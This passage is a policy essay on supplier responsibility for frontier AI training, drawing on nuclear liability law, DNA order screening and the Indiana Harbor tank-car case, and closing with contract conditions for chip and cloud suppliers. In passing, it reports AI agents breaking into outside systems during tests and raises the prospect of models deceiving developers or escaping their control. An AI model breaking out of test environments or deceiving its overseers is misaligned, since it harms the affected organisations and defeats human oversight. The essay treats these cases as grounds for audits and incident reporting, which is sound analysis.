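India took a different approach in its 2010 Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act. Many Indians remembered the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, and felt that the company had got off lightly. The Act still made the operator compensate victims first, up to a cap of 15 billion rupees. But section 17(b) let the operator recover the money from a supplier if the supplier's own act caused the accident, which included supplying equipment with "patent or latent defects". A latent defect is a hidden one, so a supplier might have to pay for a flaw it had not noticed.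 According to *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability* (Sharma, 2026), section 46 also left victims free to sue the operator under other Indian laws.

Sales of American and French reactors to India stalled, and Sharma notes that people have blamed the law. *SHANTI Act*, by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, says that the law exposed suppliers to open-ended liability and that this was a key reason foreign reactor companies were reluctant to enter India. The Indian and American governments tried to solve the problem in 2015 with an insurance pool, but CSIS's *Back in Play* reports that it never caught on, because companies disliked the price and still faced some of the risk.

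India's SHANTI Act, which received the president's assent on 20 December 2025, replaced the 2010 law and removed section 17(b), the clause on defective equipment. An operator can now recover money from a supplier only if their contract provides for it or if somebody caused the accident deliberately. The Act also raised the operator's cap for the largest reactors to 30 billion rupees, a little over $300 million. The South First's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers* reports that the Bharatiya Janata Party, now in government, opposed weakening section 17(b) in 2010, when it was in opposition.

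Rathore (2026) objects in *Shared Liability* that the old clause gave suppliers a reason to make their equipment safer. The Wire's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers* points out that the new law also bars civil courts from hearing nuclear accident claims. Sharma notes in the law's defence that an operator may still negotiate a right to recover from its supplier, but a company that refused to sell under section 17(b) is unlikely to accept the same clause in a contract. Sharma also expects the caps to be far too low for a serious accident, since the Fukushima clean-up has cost many billions of dollars.

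India's experience suggests that a supplier facing unlimited liability may leave the market instead of making a safer product, though this is only one case, and the state's monopoly on running nuclear plants was another obstacle to sales. India counted the stalled sales as a failure because it wanted more reactors. But someone who thinks frontier training is too dangerous might welcome it if liability led chip suppliers to turn frontier developers away.

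### How far reactors resemble frontier models

Nuclear reactors do well on the first two questions because electricity is useful and a reactor that could not melt down would serve its owner just as well. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, though it grants that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem unclear by comparison.

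Modern reactors are also much better understood than frontier models, so governments can demand more before approving them. Under India's draft rules of August 2026, a foreign reactor design would need approval from a trusted regulator in its home country and would already have to be running outside India, according to World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026). A frontier developer could not meet the operating requirement for its next model, because nobody has run that model yet. Nvidia's chips would meet it easily, but testing a chip provides no information about the model trained on it.

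The Pioneer's *DAE mandates insurance cover for nuclear operators* (2026) reports that the draft rules would also make operators carry insurance or other financial security. Operators would need a government licence too. In July the government told Parliament that it had not yet granted any to private companies, according to webindia123's *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted* (2026). A company does not need a licence like this to train a frontier model in the United States.

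Insurers have had decades to study reactors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that they price each site's risk carefully and have made money doing so. But their policies cap payouts, so they have never had to price the worst possible accident. Published estimates of the risk from frontier AI differ by a factor of thousands, so an insurer could hardly use them to set a premium.

A reactor accident could also do much less harm than an AI catastrophe. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes three tiers of cover under the Paris Convention: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together. If a life is worth $1 million, the €1.5 billion total would pay for fewer than 2,000 deaths. At the same rate, an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would cost $800 trillion, or about seven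 years of world output.

Compulsory insurance could still be useful for smaller AI disasters. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes liability rules for frontier developers modeled on those for nuclear power. Developers would pay for certain very serious events even if they had not been careless (strict liability). They would have to carry insurance, their liability would be capped, and victims could sue no one else. The cap would be well above what the company could pay without insurance, so victims could receive more than they would from a bankrupt firm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident. A release of radiation is easy to detect, but people might argue for years about whether a model had helped a terrorist.

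The biggest difference between the suppliers is that a reactor maker designs the dangerous machine, while a chip maker designs only the computers that a frontier developer uses to design and operate the dangerous AI system. The chip maker is more like the firm that sells a nuclear plant its pumps. A reactor maker can add a stronger containment building or a cooling system that works without electricity, so it can do far more than a chip maker to prevent an accident. It seems fair to blame the reactor maker more if it doesn't try.

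### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A biologist can design a stretch of DNA on a computer and order it like any other laboratory supply. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* credits this trade with advances in medicine, agriculture and manufacturing. But someone could order pieces of a dangerous virus and try to assemble them. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from ASPR, the US government's office for health emergencies, justifies screening by the risk that buyers without a "legitimate and peaceful purpose" might get sequences they could misuse.

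A DNA synthesis company screens each order by comparing the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA before deciding whether to ship it. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* also asks companies to keep records, because an order may look harmless on its own. A buyer could get one piece from each of five companies, and investigators would need the records to see what the pieces make together.

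American companies started screening nucleic acid orders before the government asked them to. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* traces the practice to software that private groups developed in the mid-2000s. Voluntary federal guidance followed in 2010, and the industry turned it into its own standards. In April 2024, under President Biden's executive order on AI, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy from suppliers that screened, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains, but the framework did not order anyone to screen. Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, a supplier's notice to customers, lists what compliance involves, from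 checking sequences and buyers to reporting and storing data.

This is a clever way to influence suppliers, but it leaves a large gap because someone spending private money can go to a company that does not screen. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) urged Congress to close the gap, and members of both parties have since backed the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bill that would set comprehensive screening standards. Even the 2024 rules are in doubt. In May 2025 an executive order gave agencies 90 days to revise or replace them, and Legis1 reports that the agencies still had not done so by July 2026.

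Britain's screening guidance, published in October 2024, was also voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of its Biotech Act, which needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

The GEN letter points out that many of the largest suppliers already screen and keep records, though no law requires it. A careful company still has a good reason to want a law, because each customer it questions can go to a competitor that asks nothing. A cloud firm that questioned frontier developers on its own would be in the same position.

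DNA resembles frontier training more closely than reactors do in the size of the possible harm. An engineered virus could spread around the world, and no insurance fund could pay for the damage. Such disasters also have no long record to learn from. Like the chip supplier, the DNA supplier sells an ingredient that the customer would have to turn into something dangerous.

But a DNA order reveals much more than an order for chips. A company that receives the sequence of a smallpox gene can recognise it before making it. An order for a hundred thousand accelerators reveals that somebody is planning a very large model, but not whether that model will try to deceive its developer, which the developer doesn't know yet either. Screening chip orders in the same way would quickly identify the frontier developers, but the supplier would still have to decide what to do about reputable customers with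 legitimate purposes.

DNA suppliers also can't tell from a customer check whether a well-meaning scientist should be doing the work at all. A check would have approved the scientists behind the H5N1 bird flu experiments, because their laboratory had a legitimate purpose, but critics objected to the experiments themselves. Screening mainly separates scientists from terrorists. Governments have separate rules on dangerous research, and the 2025 order told agencies to rewrite those as well.

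If frontier AI is dangerous mainly because of misuse, DNA screening is a good model for its suppliers. It is much less useful against loss of control, because there the danger comes from the respectable customer.

### A leaking tank car near Chicago

On 2 January 1979, American Cyanamid, a chemical manufacturer, filled a leased railway tank car in Louisiana with 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile. The chemical is used to make plastics, dyes, acrylic fibres and drugs, but it is also highly toxic, catches fire easily and may cause cancer. A week later the car reached a rail yard just south of Chicago, where workers noticed liquid gushing from an outlet with a broken lid. About 3,000 people had to leave their homes for a few hours, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1987). The leak injured nobody, but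 the small railway that ran the yard had to spend $981,022.75 on cleaning up.

The railway sued Cyanamid and asked the court to hold the company strictly liable, so that the railway would not have to prove who had been careless. American courts allow this for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite in a city. The district court agreed with the railway, but Judge Richard Posner reversed the decision on appeal in *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co.* (1990).

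Posner's opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*, uses an old case to show what strict liability is for. In 1822 a man in a hot-air balloon came down in a New York vegetable garden, and the crowd that ran to help him trampled the vegetables. He had to pay for the damage even though he had not been careless. More care would not have helped, because nobody at the time could steer a balloon to an exact landing. He could have prevented the damage only by flying somewhere else or not flying, and strict liability gave him a reason to consider those options.

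The tank car was different. Posner thought a leak was very unlikely if people maintained the car properly, so negligence law gave them enough reason to do so. Sending the chemical around Chicago was hardly practical, because the railways met there, and a longer route over worse track might have caused more accidents. He also noted that 52 chemicals commonly sent by rail were more hazardous than acrylonitrile, and their makers would be strictly liable too if Cyanamid were.

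Lawyers still cite the case for his next point, that abnormal danger is "a property not of substances, but of activities". The relevant activity was carrying acrylonitrile through a city, and Cyanamid's business was making the chemical. A manufacturer does not engage in an abnormally dangerous activity just because its product becomes dangerous in somebody else's hands, even if the manufacturer could foresee the danger. Other courts have followed him, including one in Nebraska in 2005, according to *Causes of Action Under § 519 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts* (2016).

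This seems to favor chip makers. Unlike acrylonitrile, an accelerator can't poison anyone if it is damaged in transit. If anything here is abnormally dangerous, it is frontier training, which is the developer's activity. The legal guide that both courts relied on lists six factors, and on most of them frontier training resembles the balloon more than the tank car.

| Consideration | Ballooning over New York, 1822 | Frontier training, 2026 |
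|---|---|---|
| Is some harm likely? | yes | yes, since AI agents have already broken into companies |
| Could the harm be great? | yes, the balloon could have hit the crowd | yes, up to human extinction |
| Does the risk remain even with reasonable care? | yes, nobody could land precisely | probably, since nobody knows how to make these models reliably safe |
| Is the activity uncommon? | yes | yes, only a few companies do it |
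| Is it in the wrong place? | yes, the countryside would have been safer | for an extinction risk, there is no safer place |
| Does the danger outweigh its value? | yes, it was for fun | unknown |

Shavell (2024) argues that limiting strict liability to uncommon activities is a serious mistake, because it exempts every common danger. Removing that limit wouldn't help frontier developers, whose activity is both dangerous and rare.

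Posner's decision to excuse Cyanamid from strict liability fits chip suppliers better than his reasons for it do. He doubted that a chemical company would "become students of railroading" to find a safer route for its goods. The railway controlled the journey. A supplier of scarce accelerators has a good deal of control over how much frontier training takes place, because it can sell fewer of them to frontier developers. Strict liability is partly meant to encourage such reductions in the scale of an activity. Posner also left open what should happen if a manufacturer could switch to a safer product or took an active part in the transport. Nvidia would seem more actively involved in its customer's work if it guaranteed the debts of a data centre for Anthropic.

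Cloud firms are even closer to the danger than chip makers. Posner distinguished earlier cases in which companies had to pay for chemicals they stored, because a storer has more control than a company that only ships. A cloud firm resembles the storer more than the shipper, since it keeps the accelerators in its own building and supplies the power while the developer trains the model, whereas a chip maker only ships the hardware.

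Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, thinks Posner reached a sensible result for doubtful reasons, and two of his criticisms matter for AI. The railway had agreed to handle cars full of hazardous chemicals, so Sykes would have paid more attention to the argument that it had accepted the risk. The people whom frontier training endangers have made no such agreement. Sykes also reports that when the case went back to the lower court, the judge refused to rule that Cyanamid had been careless, as the railway had asked, because Cyanamid had some evidence that vandals or debris on the track might have damaged the car. Several companies had handled the car, and it was hard to prove which was at fault. After an AI disaster, the chip maker, the cloud firm, the developer and the user could similarly blame each other.

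Posner was also choosing the rule that would prevent accidents most cheaply. He did not ask, as Trusilo and Danks would, whether a manufacturer that could foresee the danger ought to feel responsible.

### Which comparison fits best

| | Beneficial activity? | Harm a side effect? | Can the supplier make it safer? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor maker | yes | yes | a great deal, by better design | operators' insurance, then a shared fund or governments |
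| DNA supplier | yes, except for the rare criminal buyer | in an accident, but not in an attack | yes, by stopping suspicious orders | mostly the victims |
| Chemical maker | yes | yes | a little, by checking the tank car | whoever was careless, if anyone can prove it |
| Supplier of frontier training | mostly, but the expected value is unknown | mostly | to some extent, through security and choice of customers | mostly the victims |
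| Seller of arms to a murderous regime | no | no | hardly, except by refusing | mostly the victims |

The reactor maker of the 1950s is probably the closest match. It supplied well-meaning customers in a new and promising industry, had no long record of accidents to consult, and knew that a bad accident could hurt many bystanders. The chemical case is a weaker match because people already knew how to move acrylonitrile safely, and DNA screening is weaker because it is mainly a defence against bad customers. But the chemical case shows why the danger belongs to the customer's activity, and the DNA case shows what a supplier of ingredients can check, neither of which the reactor comparison shows.

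Comparing frontier AI to an early nuclear reactor may understate the danger of AI, since even an early reactor could not have killed everyone. But if a small chance of a regional disaster was enough to justify licences, inspections and compulsory insurance, a similar chance of a worldwide disaster should justify at least as much.

A company selling a nuclear reactor should consider whether the buyer means well and whether the buyer can run it safely. It would be reckless to sell one to a well-meaning electricity company that had no licence, no insurance and no knowledge of how to stop a meltdown, however much the town needed the power. The arms comparison leaves out this second question because it focuses on the buyer's character. By that standard, a supplier to OpenAI or Anthropic has little to worry about, since neither company wants to hurt anybody.

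The reactor comparison is also more favorable to suppliers in one way, because refusing to sell isn't the obvious answer. People who worried about reactors could ask for thicker walls, better-trained staff and an inspector with the power to shut the plant down. With those in place, the supplier could sell with a fairly clear conscience.

Reactor suppliers got their legal protection in a bargain that required operators to carry insurance and contribute to a common fund. Chip suppliers already have much of this protection, since a suit for aiding a developer would be hard to win, but no comparable fund covers harm caused by developers. Even if Congress created one, it could compensate people only if a disaster left survivors and an economy able to finance the payments. For anything worse, safeguards would have to work before the training run, as DNA screening does before an order ships.

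## Deciding whether to sell, sell on conditions or refuse

A cloud firm that receives an order for 100,000 accelerators has to decide whether to fill it. The firm, or anyone who wants to judge its decision, can work through these questions:

1. Who is the customer, and what will it use the computing for? If it isn't planning frontier training and nothing else about the order looks suspicious, sell.
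2. If it is planning frontier training, how does it keep the risk down, and has anyone outside the company checked?
3. How much would this order add to the risk and to the benefits?
4. Which conditions would make the training safer, and could the supplier enforce them?
5. Would the remaining risk be acceptable? If so, sell on those conditions. If the answer depends on evidence that will arrive soon, wait for it. Otherwise refuse.
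6. What later news should make the supplier reconsider?

Question 1 covers the first layer of dual use, and a supplier can mostly answer it by finding out who its customers are. The other questions cover the second layer, where knowing the customer is not enough.

### What a customer check can find

Banks have to find out who their customers are and where their money comes from, a practice called "know your customer". In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for cloud computing. *Know Your Cloud Customer* (Egan, Simon and colleagues, 2024) explains that American cloud firms would have had to identify, assess and track their foreign customers. The department could also have banned or restricted dealings with particular foreigners who had abused American cloud services. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial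 Intelligence* adds that the duties would have extended to foreign resellers, so customers could not have avoided the checks by buying through one.

The Commerce Department's know-your-customer rule for AI cloud providers was still a proposal in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. It was based on two executive orders, one from 2021 about cyberattacks and President Biden's 2023 order on AI. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists the Biden order as defunct, which leaves only the 2021 order to support the rule.

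Even if the rule had been finished, it would not have applied to OpenAI or Anthropic, because it covered only foreign customers. Extending it to Americans would not help much, because a reckless developer could pass as easily as a careful one. Even a perfect check would show that the company is real, that its money is clean and that it plans to train a frontier model. Like the checks on people who order DNA, these checks catch impostors and criminals, but the danger in frontier training comes partly from honest customers doing what they said they would do.

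The supplier therefore should ask how the developer works, including what tests it runs before and during training, how it protects the model's weights, and what it changed after its last serious incident. One clear warning sign is that the developer can't name anyone with the authority to stop a training run, because this suggests it probably hasn't given much thought to stopping one.

### Causing harm, contributing to it and being linked to it

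The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights distinguish between harm that a company causes, harm it contributes to, and harm directly linked to it through a business relationship. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, applies the same distinction in its voluntary *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which lists chip makers and cloud firms among the companies it is for. The guidance covers potential as well as actual harm, so a supplier that follows it cannot wait for a disaster before acting.

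A company that causes harm should stop and make amends. A company that contributes to harm should stop contributing, make amends for its part, and use its influence to reduce the remaining danger. A company that is only linked to the harm should use whatever influence it has over the company responsible.

The OECD illustrates contribution with a firm that sells software for monitoring workers, which can flag signs such as frequent complaints about the company. An employer with a record of illegal union-busting buys the software and uses it to identify and dismiss organisers. The seller contributed to this because it designed a product that was likely to be harmful, left out adequate safeguards, and sold it to a customer whose record made the harm more likely. In a second example, a university gets the same software for a productivity study and secretly uses it on its own staff. Here the seller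 did not substantially help to bring about the harm, because the stated use was harmless and nothing about the university suggested otherwise.

If frontier training wrongly endangers people, the developer causes that danger. A cloud firm that builds a cluster for a developer with poor safeguards would seem to contribute to it, because the firm provides substantial help and knows what the help is for. A chip maker whose products reach the developer through the cloud firm may only be linked to the danger. But the OECD warns that a link can become a contribution if a company keeps doing business with the firm responsible without taking steps to reduce the risk. Nvidia could therefore start out only linked to the danger a reckless developer creates, and come to contribute to it by filling the developer's orders year after year without asking any questions.

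The OECD framework is more useful for deciding what a supplier should do than for judging how dangerous frontier training is. It ranks harms by likelihood and severity, and judges severity by how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can repair it. Extinction is as severe as a harm can be on all three measures, but people disagree about how likely it is, and the guidance does not settle that. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, complained that the final text fails to identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment.

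### What speaks for each answer

Selling without conditions is quick and cheap, and it leaves safety decisions to the developer, which knows far more about its models than the supplier does. It is the right choice for the hospital, the games studio and most other customers. For a frontier developer, it makes sense only if the supplier has good reason to think the risk is tiny. Someone who has studied the evidence and agrees with Yann LeCun could defend selling on that basis.

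Selling on conditions keeps the benefits and gives the developer a commercial reason to be careful. The OECD suggests writing such conditions into contracts and rewarding good conduct with long-term deals and future orders. Four conditions seem especially useful for frontier training, though each has an obvious weakness.

The first is a published safety framework, in which the developer explains how it will test for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* records that AI companies promised to assess risks before they deploy a model and, where appropriate, before and during training. But a developer writes its own framework and can rewrite it when a competitor gets ahead, so the contract should require the developer to warn the supplier before weakening the framework.

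An outside audit shows whether the developer does what it says it does. But the developer usually pays the auditor, and an auditor can find that every control works as planned even when the plan is too weak. The supplier should see the auditor's main findings, including any that the developer disputes.

The developer should also report incidents, including those involving unreleased models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta has disclosed a testing incident too, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A contract that covered only released models would have missed these cases. The contract also should not penalise a developer just for reporting, or the developer will report less.

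Finally, the supplier can reserve the right to suspend service. Without that right, the supplier can do little more than complain when a developer breaks the other conditions.

Delay makes sense when the supplier is waiting for something specific, such as an auditor's report or a fix for weak security. The OECD also suggests that a developer that isn't confident it can train a safe model at the planned size could train a smaller one first. A supplier could deliver a quarter of the cluster for the smaller model and the rest after the developer had published its test results. But if the larger model would have led to a cure, people will die because of the delay, so the supplier should set a date for its decision.

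According to the OECD, a company should usually end a business relationship only as a last resort: when attempts to reduce the harm have failed, when no such attempt could work, or when the harm is too severe. A critic such as Olle Häggström, who thinks that frontier training is already impermissible, could argue that the harm is already too severe. A supplier that agrees with him should refuse every frontier developer, because no contract can give a developer the consent of the people it endangers.

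Refusal may prevent less harm than conditions do, though. Suppose refusing an order has a 20% chance of stopping a training run, because the developer can probably find the computing elsewhere. Conditions that cut the run's risk by 30% would prevent more expected harm than refusal. If computing were so scarce that refusal had a 60% chance of stopping the run, refusal would prevent more. So a supplier of something very scarce should take refusal more seriously than a supplier with many rivals. This comparison leaves out whatever good the run would do, and it does not make a wrongful run permissible.

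### A delivered chip and a running service

A chip maker can't easily get an accelerator back once it has shipped. The maker can withhold technical support and software updates, which the OECD mentions as ways to influence a customer after a sale, but a chip without updates can still train a model. Any conditions on the chip's use therefore have to be in the contract before it ships.

The chip maker's main influence over a developer comes from its control of the next order. If a developer quadruples its computing power every year, as in Epoch AI's illustration, three quarters of what it will have in a year has not arrived yet. The chip maker could move a developer that breaks its promises to the back of the queue. This works only while chips are scarce and the developer is still growing, and both could change.

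A cloud firm keeps the machines and can switch them off, so it should agree with the developer in advance on what would justify suspension, such as a missed audit, an incident the developer hid, or signs that a model was operating outside the developer's control. Otherwise, the two companies would be arguing about the contract during an emergency.

Switching off a whole cluster would also cut off anyone using the developer's finished models, perhaps including a clinic. The contract should therefore let the supplier stop training and experiments while keeping ordinary services running, which is easier if the two run on separate machines. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a pause of a few weeks would not normally destroy the work. But suspension would not affect weights that someone has already copied to another data centre, and a developer that rents from several suppliers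 could move its work to another one.

A cloud firm may also be afraid to use its right to suspend a tenant. If that tenant provides most of the firm's income and the firm owes billions for the building, the suspension could bankrupt it. Nvidia would have a similar problem if it guaranteed Nscale's debts, since it could lose money whenever the Anthropic project stopped. Nvidia would have the most leverage to demand conditions just before it signed the guarantee, and much less afterwards.

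### What Nvidia and the other suppliers have promised

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Under the accord, as Mascellino describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have controls to monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check these controls, an outside auditor should assess whether they work, and an independent committee of the board should oversee all of this.

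Nvidia signed the accord and also helped to develop it. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg drafted the accord after discussing it with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who helped to shape the text and gather support. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft were at the same lunch, but neither company signed.

The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December, the six companies agreed to some dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

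| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | set up its own team to check that its models are safe |
| End of December 2026 | engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping its promises |

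One purpose of these controls is to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December and still have no findings a year later.

The accord is also mostly about a company's own models. Nvidia makes some models, so the promises apply to it, but an audit of those models would not reveal what its customers do with its chips. None of the commitments that Mascellino and Stan describe would require Nvidia to examine a developer before selling to it. Google and SpaceX are in the same position when they rent computing to Anthropic.

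Still, the accord makes conditions easier to ask for. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX have all agreed to hire outside auditors, so a supplier that asked to see an audit would be asking for little beyond what they have already accepted in principle. Trump called the accord "morally binding". A supplier could put the same promises in a contract, set a deadline for the auditor's findings, and specify what happens if the developer misses it. Amazon and Microsoft could do this too, even though they did not sign the accord.

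### Four customers

A university laboratory wants 200 accelerators to study how proteins fold. The supplier confirms that the laboratory exists and that the order suits the project, then sells. If a student later misuses the machines in a way nobody could have expected, the supplier is like the seller of monitoring software in the OECD's university example. But a plan to use 20,000 accelerators for a general-purpose model would be frontier training or close to it, and the supplier should treat the university like any other developer. A small model trained on data about dangerous viruses could also deserve more questions, even though it needs few chips. The OECD recommends setting criteria in advance for sending unusual orders to closer review, so that ordinary ones can go through quickly. It also suggests considering responsible conduct when rewarding sales teams, which seems wise because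 salespeople on commission have little reason to flag a large order.

The second customer is a frontier developer with strong safeguards. It publishes its safety framework, gives auditors real access, admits its mistakes and has delayed a model that did badly in tests. The supplier should make these practices conditions of the contract, because the contract may last for years and the developer may become less careful if a rival overtakes it. The conditions would be a small burden for a careful developer. This is probably the best case for selling, but the sale is still not safe, and a supplier that thinks even careful training has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe should not sell.

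A well-funded developer might have no safety framework or other safeguards, refuse to admit an auditor and regard safety as a distraction. If it also broke no laws and sincerely wanted to cure cancer, it would pass any customer check. The supplier should still hold the order and explain what it needs to see. It could offer security advice or time to prepare for an audit, and could supply a smaller cluster for work that is clearly not at the frontier. If the developer still refuses, the supplier should turn down the order. Filling it would substantially help a company that the supplier knew was ignoring the danger, which is contribution by the OECD's standard and reckless complicity by Kadish's.

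The last customer is an army that wants to train a frontier model. The arms comparison applies more directly here than to an ordinary developer. If the government tortures dissidents or attacks its neighbours, the supplier should refuse, since better safety tests would only give it a more reliable weapon. If the army defends a peaceful democracy, Christensen's argument for legitimate arms sales may apply, but the supplier still has to consider the catastrophic risk, and secrecy makes that difficult. The army may not let an ordinary auditor in or tell a cloud firm about incidents, and it would not want a company to be able to switch off its systems in a war. The supplier could instead ask for an inspector with a security clearance who reports to the legislature, and for limits on connecting the model to weapons. Without any independent check, the supplier has much less reason to trust the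 army than to trust a developer that publishes its results. An order for software to manage spare parts needs none of these precautions.

### Mistakes to watch for

Both suppliers and their critics can go wrong in ways that are fairly easy to spot.

| Mistake | Typical sign | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Using the first layer to answer a question about the second | "Nearly all our customers do harmless work", in reply to a question about one frontier developer | look at that developer's training |
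| Judging the buyer's character and not its project | "They are a responsible company", with no test results or audit | ask how the developer would notice a dangerous model and stop it |
| Discounting a risk that the contract has removed | including the chance that the chips go elsewhere, when the contract names the developer | treat frontier training as certain |
| Taking a promise for a result | citing the date for hiring an auditor as if it were a finding | ask what the auditor found |
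| Treating all chips as weapons | an argument that would also condemn a sale to a cancer hospital | say which customer and which activity is dangerous |
| Treating refusal as free | no mention of what the training might have achieved, or of whether it would stop | compare refusal with conditions and delay |

Having one reckless customer does not make a supplier's other sales wrong. A critic who condemns the whole business needs evidence about those other sales too.

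### Should private companies be doing this?

If Nvidia could decide which companies may train frontier models, its unelected chief executive, Jensen Huang, would have a power that most people would rather leave to a government. Some suppliers also compete with their customers. Google and SpaceX both train their own models and supply Anthropic, so either could slow down a rival and claim to be doing it for safety.

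This is a good objection to secret or arbitrary conditions, but less persuasive against conditions in general. A bank that won't lend money for an uninsured house is deciding what it is willing to be part of, not acting as a regulator, even though its terms affect how people live. An unelected supplier that sells to everyone is also making a decision that affects the public.

The US government has also left much of the responsibility for safety to AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with these companies over regulating them. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters the companies understood they had to "self-police". If suppliers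 then leave safety to the government, the public gets very little protection from either.

To avoid abusing their position, suppliers can publish their conditions, apply them equally to every frontier developer, including their own AI laboratories, and base them on standards that the developers have already accepted. An independent auditor can examine a developer's secrets and give the supplier only the conclusions, so that Google, for example, doesn't have to learn how Anthropic trains its models. A supplier that refuses an order should give the developer written reasons and a chance to correct the problem.

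An agreement among several suppliers to turn the same developer away would be riskier, because competition law limits what rivals may do together. The OECD advises companies to consult the competition authorities when in doubt and to be open about any joint scheme. It adds that cooperation on responsible conduct does not usually break these laws, but a boycott of a competitor would be much harder to defend than a shared form for reporting incidents.

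A law would be better than private contracts because it would apply to every supplier and developer, and voters could replace the legislators who wrote it. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the accord itself includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". Until such a law exists, a supplier that uses the objection to avoid setting conditions should at least support one, and it can hardly do that while lobbying against the bills that legislators propose.
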